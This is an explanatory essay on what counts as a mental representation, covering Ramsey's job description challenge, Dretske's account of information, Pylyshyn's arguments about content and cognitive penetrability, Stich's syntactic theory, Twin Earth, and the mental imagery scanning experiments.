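# What counts as a mental representation

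## What a mental representation is and how one is tested for

A mental representation is a state or structure inside a person, an animal or a machine that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. The belief that Columbus is the capital of Ohio is a standard example. Psychologists also count memories, mental images and perceptions. Neuroscientists look for representations in patterns of firing neurons, and AI researchers look for them in the activity of artificial neural networks. All of them use the idea to explain behaviour. They might propose, for example, that a rat turns left in a maze because something in its brain stands for the place where the food is. Philosophers ask what the brain or network must be like for such an explanation to be literally true.

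### A map with a misplaced bridge

Suppose a mapmaker draws a footbridge at the second bend of a river when it stands at the third. The paper and ink are the map's vehicle, the physical thing that carries its content. The content is what the map shows: the river, the paths, and a bridge at the second bend. A coffee stain in the margin changes the vehicle but not the content, and a phone screen can carry the same content. In a brain, the vehicle would be something like a pattern of neural activity.

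A representation's content sets a standard that the world may or may not meet. The sentence "There is a bridge at the second bend" is either true or false, and philosophers call the way the world must be for it to be true its truth conditions. Maps are rarely just right or wrong: this one has the river and the paths right and one bridge wrong, so it is mostly accurate, and it would be less accurate if the bridge were five bends out. The wider notion of accuracy conditions also covers maps, pictures and perceptions. Blueprints and intentions, by contrast, have content about what to do. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward 2026) argues that philosophers have neglected these "directive" contents, which people describe as satisfied or unsatisfied rather than true or false.

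A walker who trusts the map goes to the second bend and finds water but no bridge. This is misrepresentation, because the map still has its content even though that content is false. The content also helps explain the walker's route, which makes sense only if we mention where the map showed the bridge. Neither the chemistry of the ink nor the bridge's real location would explain it.

Maps are an awkward model for the mind, however, because they have readers. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his book *Representation Reconsidered*, the philosopher William Ramsey (2007) imagines driftwood on an uninhabited beach that happens to trace the route to a nearby lake. Intuitively, the wood represents nothing until someone uses it as a map. Inside a head there is nobody to do that. If a theorist puts a reader in the brain to interpret the brain's maps, that reader will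 need beliefs and goals of its own, which are more representations and so require another reader. Ramsey takes this regress from Daniel Dennett. To stop it, a theory has to describe a way of using representations that doesn't require the user to already have a mind.

### Why correlation is not enough

One way to define representation without relying on a reader is to start from correlations in nature. Many trees add about one ring a year, so the number of rings correlates with the tree's age. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that the rings carry information about age whether or not anyone counts them. But Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability*, a survey by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, that philosophers and cognitive scientists typically require more of a representation than carrying information.

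One problem with equating representation with correlation is that correlation is symmetric. If the rings represent the tree's age because the two correlate, then the age also represents the rings. But a valley does not represent the map that represents it. Another problem is that the ring count correlates with the tree's age, the number of summers it has lived through and the number of times the Earth has circled the Sun in that period, and the correlation does not determine which of these the rings represent. The tree also does nothing with its rings. A forester can make them a sign of age, as the newcomer on the beach did with the driftwood, but then the forester is using them, not the tree.

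The most serious trouble is error. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, sets out how Dretske defined information. An inner unit v carries the information i only if

P(i | v) = 1,

where i is the smallest set of conditions such that one of them is bound to hold whenever v is active. Take a unit in someone's brain that becomes active at cows and now and then, by mistake, at horses. The probability of a cow, given v, is then below 1, so v does not carry the information that a cow is present. It carries the information "cow or horse", and that is right on every occasion. If a large dog can also set the unit off, the set grows to take in large dogs. Information in this sense cannot be false. Dretske accepted the consequence: carrying information is not yet representing, because whatever represents must be able to get things wrong.

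### Ramsey's job description challenge

Ramsey complains that many scientists find an inner state that responds to something and call it a representation, without saying what the state does that makes the word appropriate. He compares them to a biologist who calls a structure a pump but, when asked how it pumps, says only that it absorbs a certain chemical, which is what a sponge does. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, raises the same problem with a physiologist who claims that kidneys filter blood using representations. Even if the physiologist explained the filtering very well, we would still want to know what is representational about it.

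Ramsey's "job description challenge" is to explain, in causal or computational terms, how a state functions as a representation in a system, and in particular how having content bears on what the state does there. A theorist can fail by leaving the interpreting unexplained, which in effect assumes a little reader inside the system. A theorist can also fail by explaining it with something so ordinary that representations turn up everywhere, even where a state is only a causal relay, triggered by one event and triggering another.

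A scientist might answer that scientists can define technical terms however they like, whatever the words ordinarily mean. The psychologist Herbert Roitblat defined a representation as any internal change caused by experience, and there is little room to dispute that representations in that sense exist. Ramsey replies with an imaginary "representational theory of disease" in which the things called representations are ordinary bacteria and viruses. These would explain a lot about disease, but the notion of representation would play no part in the explanation. He adds that people who use the word also bring in its usual associations, above all the idea that a system can go wrong because it misrepresents the world. They aren't entitled to that idea if the state they call a representation cannot misrepresent.

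Ramsey's (2007) main target, in *The receptor notion and its problems*, is the receptor notion, also known in neuroscience as the detector notion. As Akagi defines it in *Representation re-construed*, a state s represents a state of affairs p if p regularly and reliably causes s. Scientists apply the notion to cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges, to cells in the frog that respond to flies, and to the prey-detecting mechanism of the Venus flytrap. But pulling the trigger of a gun regularly and reliably moves the firing pin, so by the same definition the firing pin represents the state of the trigger. Ramsey thinks this is absurd and concludes that receptors are relays. Ward recounts that Ramsey makes the same point about the immune system, which responds dependably to infections, although we do not suppose that its job is to represent them.

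Ramsey thinks some posits do pass. An internal model can stand in for an outside system if its parts stand in the same relations as the system's parts, much as one can plan a route on a map before walking it. Ramsey finds such structural models in the older, symbol-based theories of cognition and doubts that the newer neural-network theories contain many. Morgan argues that when structural models and receptors are carefully defined, anything that counts as one also counts as the other, and that even plants have structural models. If so, passing Ramsey's challenge is not enough to make a representation *mental*.

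### Can a receptor qualify?

The best-known defense of receptors is that the right use can turn one into a representation. Dretske looked for that use in learning. Suppose the earlier unit, which responds to cows and sometimes to horses, led the animal's owner to fetch a milking stool, and a cow was there whenever fetching it paid off. The reward strengthens the link between the unit and fetching the stool. Dretske held that from then on the unit has the function of indicating cows, so it misrepresents when a horse sets it off.

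On this account, the unit's physical state, not its content, moves the muscles. The content explains why the unit came to control stool-fetching rather than, say, saddle-fetching. Dretske called this a structuring cause, as opposed to the triggering cause that starts a particular movement.

Rupert builds on this with cognitive science in mind, whereas Dretske was thinking of everyday talk about beliefs and reasons. For Rupert, a detector becomes a mental representation when it belongs to a cognitive architecture that accounts for intelligent behaviour, helps to guide behaviour towards what the theory assigns as its content, and comes to play this part through processes distinctive of cognition, such as learning from errors. He also answers the objection that the ingredients of representation are too common, arguing that widespread ingredients can make up something special. Electrostatic forces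 act everywhere in nature and play a part in the transcription of DNA, yet nobody infers that nucleic acids are not a proper topic for biology.

That answer seems right but incomplete. Ramsey also objected that receptors do the same thing inside a mind as outside one, and he thought this objection held even against receptors that had acquired a function. Two of Rupert's conditions concern what surrounds a state, and a sceptic can grant both and still regard the state as a relay. The condition about guiding behaviour answers the objection better. A firing pin has one effect, whereas an edge-detecting cell contributes to seeing a table, and the person who sees it may put a cup on it or push it against the door to keep intruders out. Rupert stresses this variety of uses, and it is hard to describe them without mentioning the edge. Akagi responds differently. He agrees that the firing pin represents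 nothing, but doubts that the bare receptor notion fairly describes how cognitive scientists decide what represents what.

### Three tests

The two sides agree on more than the quarrel suggests. Morgan finds three features at the centre of Ramsey's account: a representation is about something, it can misrepresent, and its content matters to what it causes. Rupert wants much the same from a detector. Put as tests for any claim that an inner state represents, the demands are these:

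1. Explanatory role. The content has to help explain what the system does, beyond what the physical or computational properties of the vehicle explain.
2. Correctness conditions. There has to be a way the world could be that would make the state correct, either true or accurate.
3. Possible error. The state has to be able to keep its content when the world is not that way.

A state can have correctness conditions without being capable of error. On Dretske's account of information, a unit that responds to cows, horses and large dogs carries the information "cow or horse or large dog." The unit can never be active unless that condition is met, so it cannot misrepresent. Some theorists add that one should not posit representations beyond what explanation requires.

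### Three levels of usage

Scientists often mean something less demanding by "represents". Baker and colleagues sort the usage they found in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels, according to whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful and in a usable format, and whether the system uses it.

At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. Heart rate represents excitement, and each layer of a neural network represents the network's input. This usage is common in machine learning, and it is useful because researchers can study how much a layer retains about the input without first settling a philosophical dispute. But Level 1 has no notion of error. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. The statistical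 link between stimulus and inner state is as strong in this person as in anyone else, so Level 1 gives no grounds for saying that the visual system misrepresents where the object is. A Level 1 state also has no settled content that could be correct or incorrect. A cell in the primary visual cortex may correlate with an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a patch of texture, and at Level 1 it represents all of them. States at this level can contribute to explanations, but they do so through their correlations. Carrying information is not enough to meet any of the three tests.

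At Level 2, researchers also ask whether the information bears on the system's goals and whether it is in a format the system could use. They usually test this by training a simple decoder, called a probe in work on neural networks, to read off some property from the activity. The decoder is often linear, meaning that it takes a weighted sum of the activity. The retina's output contains information about which object a person is looking at, but the information is so tangled that a linear decoder can extract it only later, from activity in the inferotemporal cortex. Processing never adds information about the stimulus, but it can make the existing information easier to use. This gives the intermediate stages a purpose that Level 1 leaves out.

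At Level 2, a state has correctness conditions and can be in error. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. Suppose that the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, responds to the outlet in just the same way. At Level 1, its response represents "face or face-like thing" and is correct. At Level 2, if the region's task is to help identify other people, the same response is a misrepresentation. These correctness conditions depend on the researcher's choice of task, and in other cases on the choice of decoder. Two researchers who describe the task differently may assign different contents, and nothing at Level 2 decides between them. The explanatory test is only half met, because a successful decoder shows how the system *could* do what it does, but the state may still have no effect on anything downstream.

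Level 3 concerns whether the system actually uses the inner state. The standard way to test this is to change the state and observe what happens. In one well-known series of experiments, a monkey judges which way a field of dots is mostly moving. Many parts of its nervous system carry information about the motion, but interventions on a visual area called MT change the monkey's decisions, so MT counts as a representation at this level. Stimulating the fusiform face area produces face-like experiences, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. For a large language model, the corresponding evidence would be that changes to an internal state alter the output in predictable ways.

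Error is also identified differently here. When a hand closes on empty space, the researcher looks for the state that had the effect it would have had if an object had been there. The prism glasses case also counts as an error, though perhaps one of misuse, since the information about the object's location is intact but the reaching system uses it wrongly.

The explanatory test can be fully met only at level 3, but causal influence is not enough to meet it, since the firing pin also influences what happens next. Baker and colleagues make the related point that the effects have to be those one would expect from the proposed content. If they are, the state has correctness conditions and can be found to be in error, and the evidence for all three tests comes from the system's own behaviour.

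The levels are not cumulative. When a mouse's brain traces a path through a maze that the mouse has never run, the activity may be useful for planning without carrying information about anything current, so it fits Level 2 better than Level 1. An intervention can show that a system uses a state without showing the state's format or content. Baker and colleagues decline to call any level the correct one, which is fair as a description of several sciences. But it means that "the network represents X" may refer to a correlation, a successful probe or a successful intervention, and a reader has to find out which before asking whether the claim is true.

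### Whether a state represents, and what

Ramsey separates two easily confused questions: what makes a state function as a representation at all, and what gives it its particular content. In his example, a compass needle serves as a representation because people consult it to find their way. It stands for magnetic north in particular because its position depends on where magnetic north is. Someone could understand the physics of that dependence perfectly without knowing that travellers steer by the needle.

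He thinks the question of function is more urgent for psychology. A theorist need not know how a state gets its content, as long as the explanation has to include something that does a representation's job. If it doesn't, the theory isn't representational. Research on frogs shows how separate the questions of function and content can be in practice. Neuroscientists have known for decades that the optic tectum, a part of the frog's brain, responds to small, dark, moving spots and mediates the strike at prey, but they still disagree about what that response represents. Philosophers have tried to determine such contents by what a state causally depends on, its evolutionary function, and its role among other states.

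Whether a state can be in error depends on what it represents, so the test of possible error cannot fully separate the question of whether a state represents from the question of what it represents. Suppose a horse walks into the barn, the cow unit becomes active, and someone prepares to milk the horse. The unit has misrepresented the horse if its content is "cow", but not if its content is "cow or horse", in which case the error occurred at a later stage.

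## Dialling an emergency number, and what content explains

In *Computation and cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn describes a pedestrian who sees a car accident, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows the North American emergency number will expect the next digit to be another 1, and will nearly always be right.

A physical description of what the pedestrian has done so far, including the path of his legs, the angle of his arm and the pressure of his finger, gives no reason to expect the third digit to be a 1 rather than a 7. Other telephone numbers also begin with 9 and 1, and a man phoning a friend might have moved his finger in the same way. We predict a 1 because we take the pedestrian to believe that someone in the car is hurt and that dialling 911 brings an ambulance, and to want an ambulance to come.

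With far better neuroscience than anyone has, somebody might calculate from the state of every neuron in his brain that his finger will land on the 1. The example is consistent with this, but we would learn very little from the calculation about the next pedestrian, who has a different brain and a phone with a rotary dial, or about one with a broken arm who shouts to a shopkeeper to call for help. These people make quite different movements, yet we explain what they do in the same way.

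We can also use the explanation to predict how the behaviour would change if the beliefs did. If a bystander called out that an ambulance was already on its way, the pedestrian would probably hang up. A visitor from Britain who thought the number was 999 would dial a second 9. If the crash were a film stunt, a pedestrian who hadn't noticed the cameras would still dial 911. His belief that someone is hurt would be false, but it would still explain the call. So this belief has an explanatory role, has truth conditions, and can be in error.

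### The argument from generalisations

The general argument behind cases like this one has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human behaviour shows regularities that hold across physically different situations and physically different movements.
2. Only a vocabulary of content, which mentions what people believe and want, can state these regularities.
3. A science of behaviour has to state them.
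4. So a science of behaviour should posit states with content.

In a later essay, *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn illustrates the first two premises with a psychologist who puts up a poster offering money to people who take part in an experiment. The psychologist can predict that some readers will turn up at the stated time. The exact words and layout don't matter, because any poster with the same meaning would do. There is no limit to the number of such posters, and they share no physical property that sets them apart from other posters. Pylyshyn points out that behaviourists, who denied that meanings had any place in predicting behaviour, recruited their subjects this way too.

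Listing all the physical forms that the poster could take would not replace the vocabulary of content, because the list would never end and would give no reason why the next item belonged on it. Other sciences besides psychology also need categories that physics lacks. A payment can be a coin, a mark on paper or a code sent over a network, and an economist who could describe only the movements of metal and paper would never find the law of supply and demand.

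The third premise is easier to doubt. Pylyshyn insists that nobody can decide in advance which regularities a science will explain. Physics doesn't explain why one part of a table is dustier than another, and we don't count that as a failure. He even expects that psychology may have to give up the categories "voluntary" and "conscious". It might have to give up "believes" too, but Pylyshyn argues that this category already works too well to abandon. People who have heard about a lecture arrive in the right room at the right hour, and they would not have come if they had thought the announcement was a practical joke. Scientific psychology rarely predicts anything so reliably. This is a good reason to keep the vocabulary until something better turns up, though it doesn't show that nothing will.

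The premises alone also don't establish the conclusion. We can predict what a chess computer will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals, even if we know nothing about its insides. Daniel Dennett calls this taking the "intentional stance". Someone could therefore agree that we need the vocabulary of content and still doubt that each belief we mention corresponds to a separate inner state. To establish the conclusion, Pylyshyn needs an account of how states with content could produce behaviour, and he thinks computers provide one.

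### Attending a conference and mixing colours

Some regularities in what people do and experience do not depend on what they believe. In *Rules and Representations*, a talk written for a conference in Israel, Pylyshyn (1988) compared explaining his own presence at the conference with explaining how perceived colours mix. He was there because he had been invited and wanted to persuade the audience of certain claims. Perceived red and perceived yellow, however, give perceived orange whatever the viewer believes about the objects in front of him or the science of colour, and nobody would explain this by appeal to the viewer's goals.

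The two regularities need not differ much in reliability. Pylyshyn noted that, judging by his recent travels, he accepted invitations quite reliably. The regularities differ in how they can break down. If someone had persuaded him that the conference was cancelled, he would have stayed at home, whether or not it was true. Flu might also have kept him at home, but without changing his belief that the conference was on. Pylyshyn calls a process "cognitively penetrable" when changes in belief alter it in a rational way.

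He therefore allows for several kinds of explanation of what a person does. Biology explains why alcohol slows people's reactions. He places a third level, that of symbols, between biology and belief, and illustrates it with a computer running a model of the economy. If the model makes a bad forecast, the cause may be a mistaken economic assumption, but it may also be a bug in the program or a power failure, which economics will not help anyone find.

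### Stich's syntactic theory of mind

The level of symbols is supposed to solve an old puzzle about how a belief's content can affect what someone does when the thing the belief is about may not exist. King Arthur's knights did certain things because they were looking for the Holy Grail, and this can be the right explanation even if there was never a Grail. But a cause has to exist, so if there was no Grail, it can't have caused what they did.

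Pylyshyn answers that the brain stores beliefs as physical codes, whose form produces the behaviour. Suppose Ann knows that John is married either to Mary or to Susan, and then learns that he isn't married to Susan. She concludes that he is married to Mary. A machine can draw the same conclusion by following a rule about shapes: given "P or Q" and "not Q", write down "P". The rule works whatever P and Q stand for, so the machine needs no information about marriage. Pylyshyn takes a computer that infers a diagnosis from symptoms as proof that a system can run entirely on physical laws and still behave in a way that makes sense in terms of what it represents.

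But if the form of the codes produces the behaviour, it is hard to see what their content explains. The philosopher Stephen Stich thought that psychology could do without content. In his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, he proposed a "syntactic theory of mind". Its central claim, quoted in Devitt's *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways* (1991), is that psychologists can match each cognitive state with an abstract string of symbols, so that the syntax of the strings describes how the states affect one another and how they are connected to stimuli and behaviour. The syntax of a string is how its symbols fit together, regardless of what they stand for.

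Stating generalizations as rules about strings works best for inference. People who believe a conditional and its first half tend to infer its second half. The corresponding rule about strings is that anyone with "if P then Q" and "P" tends to add "Q". We could try a similar rule for action. If the pedestrian has a string "Q" stored among his wants, and a string "if I do A then Q" among his beliefs, he tends to do A. So Stich can accept that something in the pedestrian's head plays the role of a belief about ambulances, but he denies that psychologists should classify it by what it is about.

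Stich also argued that content is a bad way to classify mental states because it fails for people who are very unlike us. His best-known example is Mrs T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss who would still say that President McKinley was assassinated but could not say whether he was dead. It's hard to say whether she believes that he was assassinated, and so whether a generalisation about people with that belief applies to her. But she might still reason from the sentence. If she were told, "If McKinley was assassinated, he was buried in Ohio", she might well conclude that he was buried in Ohio, and the rule about strings would cover this inference.

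The philosopher Frances Egan (1989), who later argued that content is only a gloss on computational theories of vision, disagreed with Stich. She thought that content-based theories can capture every psychological generalisation that syntactic theories can, and that content also easily explains a large class of regularities in behaviour that syntactic theories seem unable to explain.

Jerry Fodor's defence of content shows why this might be so. Fodor agreed that mental processes respond only to the form of inner symbols, but insisted that the laws of psychology mention content. Stich found this puzzling. Fodor replied, as Devitt reports, that Stich had confused a law with the mechanism behind it. For example, tall parents tend to have tall children. Genes are the mechanism, and being tall plays no part in how genes work, but the generalisation is still about height.

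Fodor added that states with the same content may differ widely in form. One pedestrian might remember the emergency number as a row of printed digits, another as a rhythm of spoken words, and a third in French. Different symbols and processes would then lead to the same phone call. A syntactic theory that describes each process separately leaves out what the three callers have in common.

Stich could answer that his strings are abstract, so he can match all three memories with a single string. But he would need a reason to group the memories together, and the obvious one is that they stand for the same number. If he appeals instead to their similar causes and effects, he has to say how similar these must be, since no two people's memories have exactly the same connections. The case of Mrs T raised much the same difficulty for content. Stich's theory is still possible, but it has lost most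 of its advantage.

Devitt also wants to keep content, but he thinks Fodor's appeal to levels is too easy to make. Anyone could defend a discredited folk opinion by declaring that it belongs to a different level from the science that has no use for it. For Devitt to accept such a defence, the folk notion must explain something that the lower-level theory doesn't, and there must be a plausible account of how the lower-level properties give rise to it. He argues that Fodor's version fails on both counts.

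Devitt objects partly because Fodor uses "formal" and "syntactic" as if they meant the same. A symbol's shape is a physical property that it has by itself. Its syntactic properties, such as being a noun, depend only on its relations to other symbols in the system. The difference matters for the emergency call because the call begins with a crash and ends with a finger on a dial, and neither is a symbol. Syntax in Devitt's sense might describe how the pedestrian gets from one thought to the next, but it can't describe how he came to have the first thought, or what the last one made him do.

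A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *The Cognitive Vocabulary*, raises a more practical doubt about whether content has a level of its own. In classical computer models, the regularities of content come from the rules for symbols. For example, if you follow the formal rules of arithmetic, your answers will be true. The doubt seems fair for a single program, but a binary calculator and a decimal one use different symbols and rules, and both will give the right answer to seven plus five. We have to mention numbers to say what the two calculators have in common.

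Fodor and Stich both had in mind a psychology in which the brain works on something like sentences. Stich later wrote that neither of their accounts fits comfortably with connectionism, the approach that models the mind with neural networks. But the argument from generalisations doesn't depend on inner sentences. If the brain turned out to contain none, people would still phone for ambulances when they believed someone was hurt. Pylyshyn would only have to find another explanation of how beliefs produce behaviour.

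### Is content causally idle?

Another objection to content is that much of it depends on things outside the head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that its rivers contain a similar-looking compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has an atom-for-atom duplicate there. When Oscar thinks that water is wet, his thought is true if and only if H₂O is wet, whereas his duplicate's corresponding thought is true if and only if XYZ is wet. The thoughts have different truth conditions, and so different contents, although the brains are exactly alike.

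In *Staving Off Catastrophe*, a review of Fodor's book *Psychosemantics*, Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) explain why this seems to be a problem for content. Scientists should classify things by their causal powers, meaning what they can bring about. If the two brains have the same causal powers, a difference in content between them makes no difference to what either can do, so psychologists have no use for it.

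When Oscar calls for water he gets H₂O, and when his duplicate calls for water he gets XYZ. Fodor, who accepted the principle about causal powers, denied that this difference in effects shows that their thoughts have different causal powers. If you can lift a chair and I can't because someone has nailed mine to the floor, that doesn't show that your biceps are stronger than mine. We have to compare powers in the same situation, and Oscar would get XYZ too if he were on Twin Earth.

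Jones and colleagues find a different reply harder to dismiss. Suppose that XYZ boils at 101°C and both Oscars are asked about the boiling point of water. Both say "Water boils at 100°C", but what Oscar says is true and what his duplicate says is false. If what someone says counts as an effect of what he believes, their beliefs do have different effects. Fodor answered that by this reasoning their brain states would differ in causal powers too, which he called grotesque. Jones and colleagues point out that he gave no argument for that. They admit that they don't understand his longer answer, and they report that Fodor himself was no longer always sure how it was supposed to work.

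Fodor's own solution was to give psychology a new kind of content, which he called narrow content. The narrow content of a thought is a function in the mathematical sense. It takes a context and gives back the truth conditions that the thought would have there. For the thought that both Oscars express with "Water is wet", the function n gives:

n(Earth) = true if and only if H₂O is wet

n(Twin Earth) = true if and only if XYZ is wet

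The two Oscars share the narrow content n because their thoughts would have the same truth conditions if they were in the same place. This makes narrow content suitable for a science that classifies duplicates alike. But Jones and colleagues suspect that a state classified only by its narrow content can't be true or false, and Fodor had said that any psychology worth calling commonsensical must posit states that can be. Without a context, n doesn't determine truth conditions. A state with only narrow content would therefore fail two of the tests for representation, because nothing would make it correct and it could never be in error.

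A simpler response, given by Tyler Burge and several other philosophers, is to reject the principle that duplicates must have the same psychological states. On this view, a relation to the outside world can be part of an explanation, most clearly when we want to explain success and failure. Imagine two pedestrians in different towns whose brains are in the same state. Each tells the operator that the crash is outside the library. One of them is right, but in the other's town the council has moved the library and the old building is now a bank, so the ambulance drives to the wrong street. Help reached one driver and not the other because one caller's belief was true and the other's was false, a difference that nothing inside their heads explains. A belief can't be true or false unless it has content.

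This reply explains only where the ambulance went. A critic can say that the callers' fingers would have moved in the same way whether or not the library had moved, and that seems correct, since the content of a belief exerts no extra force on the finger. But Dretske's point about the milking stool, that content can explain why an inner state came to control what it does, also applies here. The pedestrian learned to dial those digits in an emergency because they bring an ambulance where he lives. This fact about the world outside his head helps explain why a memory inside it now guides his finger.

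### From a person to a visual system

In a passage of *Computation and cognition* that LibreTexts quotes, Pylyshyn lists a principle of rationality first among his reasons for positing content. In the emergency call, for example, we predict the third digit by asking what it would be reasonable for the pedestrian to do, given what he believes and wants. We can't ask this about an edge detector in his visual system, which has no desires, or about his parser, the mechanism that works out the grammatical structure of the sentences he hears.

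It may still be convenient to describe such a mechanism as though it had beliefs. In his 1988 talk, Pylyshyn considers how the visual system works out the three-dimensional layout of a scene from a flat image. Indefinitely many layouts could have produced the same image, yet the system usually settles on one, usually the right one. It behaves as though it assumed, among other things, that light tends to come from above. But Pylyshyn denies that it uses a representation of this assumption. The system is built so that it tries only interpretations that fit the assumption.

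Pylyshyn allows that mechanisms inside a person can have states with content. A parser might use a symbol that stands for noun phrases, and he would say that this symbol has a meaning even though the listener isn't thinking about noun phrases. Dennett calls such contents "subpersonal". But whether the parser contains that symbol depends on how it works, and showing that the listener has beliefs and desires doesn't settle this.

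## Scanning a mental image, and Pylyshyn's Razor

People often count the windows at the front of their home by picturing the house. They say this is like looking with the mind's eye. From the 1970s onwards, psychologists argued about whether anything in the head fits that description. Pylyshyn was one of the chief sceptics, and his reasons for doubting mental pictures are closely connected to the rule philosophers call Pylyshyn's Razor.

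Both sides of this "imagery debate" agreed that mental images represent. If someone pictures a house with three windows and it has four, the image is wrong. They disagreed about the format of the images. *The Analog-Digital Distinction Fails to Explain the Perception-Thought Distinction* (Kozak, 2021) defines format as the way the mind organises information. A format is different from a vehicle, since the same .jpg file can be stored on a floppy disk or a CD.

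Pictures and sentences differ in format. Fodor pointed out that you can cut up a picture however you like and each piece will still show part of the scene. The sentence "John loves Mary" has the parts "John" and "loves Mary", but "John … Mary" is not a meaningful part of it. A sentence can also just say that John doesn't have red hair, whereas a painter has to give him hair of some other colour, or none. If mental images are like pictures, they should have distances inside them. In an image of a house, the part that stands for the door would lie between the parts that stand for the windows.

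### The island map

Stephen Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser tried to measure such distances in *Visual images preserve metric spatial information* (1978). In their best-known experiment, students learned a map of an imaginary island with seven landmarks, including a hut, a well, a lake and a tree. They practised drawing the map from memory until they could place every landmark almost exactly right. The experimenters had arranged the landmarks so that each of the 21 pairs was a different distance apart.

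The experimenters then took the map away. On each trial a student pictured the map, concentrated on one landmark, and a few seconds later heard another word. If the word named something on the map, the student had to imagine a small black speck flying there in a straight line and press a button when it arrived. If the word named something not on the map, the student pressed a different button.

The further apart two landmarks had been on the real map, the longer the students took. The average times lay very close to a straight line:

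T = a + b × d

Here d is the distance on the map, a is the time taken by everything that doesn't depend on distance, such as understanding the word and pressing the button, and b is the extra time for each centimetre. The correlation between time and distance was 0.97, where 1 would mean a perfect straight line.

In another experiment, students again pictured the map and concentrated on a landmark, but they had to say as fast as possible whether the second thing was on the map, without having to find it in the image. This time, distance didn't affect how quickly they answered.

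### Two explanations of the distance effect

The picture theory, as Pylyshyn (2002) calls it in *Mental imagery*, holds that the students' images had a spatial layout like the map's and that attention took longer to cross greater distances in them. The slope b would then reflect how the imagery system works, regardless of what the students believed about maps or specks.

Pylyshyn thinks the students used what they knew about the world to simulate looking at a map. They knew that a speck flying from the hut to the lake would pass over the places in between, and would take longer to fly farther. They thought their task was to reproduce what they would have seen, so they waited for about the right time before pressing the button. They needn't have done this deliberately or been able to put the knowledge into words. Psychologists call such knowledge "tacit". On this explanation, the students'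 representation of distances didn't need to have distances in it, just as a description of a long road doesn't have to be long.

To make this plausible, Pylyshyn asks us to imagine someone hitting a baseball into the air. Most people imagine the ball following roughly a parabola, although few of them could calculate one. They probably imagine a parabola because they have seen balls fly that way, rather than because the imagery system obeys the laws of motion. They can just as easily imagine the ball sailing off into the sky, or reaching the other side of the field without crossing the space between.

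Geometry is a better candidate for something built into imagery. We can't picture a four-dimensional block, or a cube seen from all sides at once. Pylyshyn admits that this looks like a limit on the imagery system itself. But he suggests, without claiming to settle the question, that we may just not know how such things would look, for example where their edges and shadows would fall.

Introspection is unlikely to settle it either. When we look at a real scene, we seem to have a detailed panorama in our minds. But in experiments on change blindness, viewers find it very hard to spot the difference between two alternating versions of a photograph, even when it is large and near the middle. If we overestimate how much detail we have in mind with our eyes open, our impression of looking at an inner picture with our eyes closed is weak evidence that there is one.

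An inner picture also seems to need an inner viewer. In *Representation of Knowledge* (1975), Pylyshyn complained that most psychological theories of representation rely on a hidden small person watching a screen. This is the regress that Ramsey took from Dennett. Picture theorists can avoid it by pointing to the computer program with which Kosslyn and his colleagues modelled imagery. In the program, an image is an array of cells with coordinates, and simple operations inspect the cells, so the model needs no viewer. The cells don't have to be side by side in the computer's memory, so the image is spatial only in a "functional" sense.

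Pylyshyn replies that a functional space can have any properties the theorist likes. A program can go from any cell of an array to any other in a single step. If it takes longer to reach a distant cell, the programmer has made it visit the cells in between, as something moving over a real surface must. So the array doesn't explain why scanning farther takes longer. A real surface in the brain would explain it, and Pylyshyn concludes that the picture theory explains the result only if we take the theory literally.

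### Pylyshyn's test

Suppose we find a sealed box that gives out long and short pulses. A pair of short pulses usually comes before a single short pulse, except when two long-short pairs come first. Taking the box apart wouldn't reveal a circuit that produces this pattern, because the box is sending English words in Morse code. Two short pulses stand for I, one stands for E, and long-short-long-short stands for C. The pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent German words instead, the pattern would change even though the wiring stayed the same.

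Pylyshyn uses this example to separate what a system does because of what it represents from what it does because of how it is built. He calls the fixed part of a mind its functional architecture, or cognitive architecture. It consists of the mind's basic operations, which new beliefs and goals can change only indirectly. For example, someone might read that a drug improves concentration and take it, and the drug might then change his architecture.

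To find out whether a regularity in someone's behaviour comes from the architecture, Pylyshyn proposes a test:

1. Change what the person believes, wants or takes the task to be, and keep everything else the same.
2. See whether the regularity changes.
3. If it changes, ask whether the change is a reasonable one, given the new belief or goal.
4. If the change is reasonable, the regularity comes from what the person represents. If no such change occurs, it may come from the architecture.

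The third step is needed because beliefs also have effects that aren't rational. Someone who believes there is a snake in the room may start to sweat, but he doesn't reason his way from the belief to the sweating. Pylyshyn's trip was cognitively penetrable because news that the conference was cancelled would have given him a reason to stay at home.

The distance effect turned out to be penetrable too. In his 1988 talk, Pylyshyn reported that it disappears when subjects imagine a situation in which they believe attention would switch instantly between places, such as a light going out at one landmark at the same moment as another comes on at a second landmark. The slope b then falls to about zero, although the distances on the map haven't changed. Pylyshyn thought that if subjects were slow because their attention had to cross a surface in the head, they shouldn't be able to speed up just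 by imagining something different.

He thought many other supposed features of the mind's architecture failed the test. For instance, people take longer to report a detail of something when they imagine it small, but this effect changes with what they think the task is. Even conditioning, in which people learn to respond to a signal by repeatedly experiencing what follows it, seems to be penetrable, since it can change when the experimenter shows them how the apparatus is wired. Pylyshyn said nearly every proposal about the architecture of general thought had failed in this way. He still expected psychologists to find some architecture there, because people surely can't think every logically possible thought.

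### Can people choose whether to scan?

The result with instant switches is less decisive than it looks. On a real map, you can run your finger from the hut to the lake, or lift it and put it down again at the lake. The second method may take hardly any longer for distant places, but that doesn't mean you were only simulating a journey when you used the first.

The subjects who imagined an instant switch may have changed methods in the same way, letting one image fade and forming another without scanning anything. The picture theory allows for that, and in the 1978 study distance made no difference in a task that didn't require people to search the image. So Pylyshyn's result shows that people can avoid the distance effect, but not that the time they take when they do scan an image comes from their beliefs about the world.

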